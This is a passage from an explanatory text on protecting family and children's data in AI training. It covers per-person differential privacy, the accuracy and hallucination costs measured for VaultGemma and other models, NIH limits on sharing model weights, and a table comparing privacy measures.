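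The remedy is to make D and D′ differ by everything one person contributed. Chua and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The company can use at most k records from each person and add enough noise to cover all k, or it can average the shifts from each person's records at every step and shrink each person's average instead of each record's shift. They used emails from the Enron Corporation, where the typical sender had two messages in the data and one had 5,049.

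A family photograph contains data about everyone in it. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company can choose a subset of such shared data in which nobody appears more than a set number of times. A picture of four cousins then counts toward each cousin's limit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, recommends protecting people or larger groups whenever possible, but warns that very large groups are much harder to protect.

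Per-person protection also requires the company to know who is in each file. A company that runs a story app with accounts has this information, but one that crawls the web can't tell, for example, that a baby shown on his grandmother's page also appears in his mother's video clip.

### What the protection costs

In Chua and colleagues' email experiment, a small language model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, was 19.5 without protection. It rose to 28.5 with per-person protection at ε = 8 and to 35.2 at ε = 1. On summaries of books, it rose much less, from 25.6 to 27.0 at ε = 8.

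The leading example of a language model trained privately from the start is Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights and is small by current standards. It was still the main example in a June 2026 talk by one of its developers, Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model without the protection:

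| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| General knowledge questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers could not detect any memorisation when they prompted the model with about a million passages from its training data. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Multiplying ε by the number of copies gives 14 for a one-page document included seven times. At that level, the document's presence could change the probability of a training result by a factor of about 1.2 million. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model essentially hasn't learned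 a fact that appears in a single sequence but can usually supply one that appears in many. It adds that a guarantee for each user would be better where the data map clearly to users.

Besides lowering scores, differentially private training can make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that a checker could confirm. VaultGemma scored 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points below Gemma 3 1B, and tended to state false things rather than leave gaps. On science articles from after 2020, it did about as well as GPT-2, which had never trained on them. In a separate test with invented facts, a small model trained at an ε of 13 or less learnt none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in every pass through the data.

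The rare illnesses for which children's data is most needed appear in few records, so a private model may fill the gaps with plausible but unsupported details, which is bad for medicine. Much less would be lost about asthma if the data included two thousand children who have it.

Companies can lose less accuracy by using ordinary training first and protecting only the later training on sensitive data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured the remaining loss at ε = 8. The accuracy of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights fell from 92.6 to 87.4 per cent at sorting news by topic, and from 87.2 to 79.6 per cent at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A Llama model with 1 billion weights fell from 79.5 to 48.3 per cent on the second task. This arrangement would protect Lena's recordings if they came in at the later stage, but it would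 not protect the boy's clip if the company had already crawled it for the first stage.

Training with differential privacy and a small ε per person limits how much Lena's data can affect the model, so there is little to remove if she later refuses. This doesn't carry out her refusal, but it may satisfy her if she fears exposure.

### Keeping the weights within reach

A company can't recall published weights, so it should be slow to publish any that depend on a proxy's permission. NIH already applies a similar rule to controlled human genomic data. It counts generative models trained on the data, including their weights, as derived from the data. Researchers may share such a model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew. In a later notice, NIH said it made the rule because these models may memorise and leak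 their training data, and described it as a temporary pause while it takes advice.

For a family, this means that somebody knows where every permitted copy is, and that the model has an end date. If a child withdraws before then, the project still has to retrain or delete the model, but it doesn't have to track down copies held by strangers. The drawback is that outside scientists can't check the model or build on it, and a useful tool may disappear when a grant ends. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy on which research data need controlled access. *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*, by COSSA, an association of American social scientists, lists facial imaging among the data the policy would cover.

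Limits on what a model may be used for work best alongside limits on its release. A hospital that runs a speech recogniser on its own machines can keep a promise never to use it to imitate anyone's voice. Once the weights are public, that promise is only a licence term, which someone making fake recordings of children will ignore.

| Measure | Who is protected | From what | Main cost | Does a later refusal work? |
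|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding data back | People who will be able to decide later | Training they never agreed to | Years of delay, longest for infants | Fully |
| Consent records and retraining | People whose files the company can find | Use in future models | Keeping records and a key to identities | After a year or two, in the company's own models |
| Searchable store | People whose facts the system looks up | Lasting traces in the weights | Users may see exact words; teaches no skill | At once in the store, later in backups and logs |
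| Differential privacy per person | Everyone the company can match to their files | Extraction and detection, even from published weights | Lower accuracy and more false statements | It removes nothing, but there is little to remove |
| Limits on purpose and release | Everyone in the data | Unagreed uses and untraceable copies | Outsiders can't check or reuse the model | Yes, if the company then retrains or deletes |

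​

Putting an end date on Lena's mother's permission and keeping the model weights on the company's servers would have been a small burden in 2026. Lena's recordings would then drop out of the training data in 2038 without her having to send a letter, and the last model trained on them would probably be retired within about two years. Until 2038, the company could go on training on her voice, as her mother had allowed.
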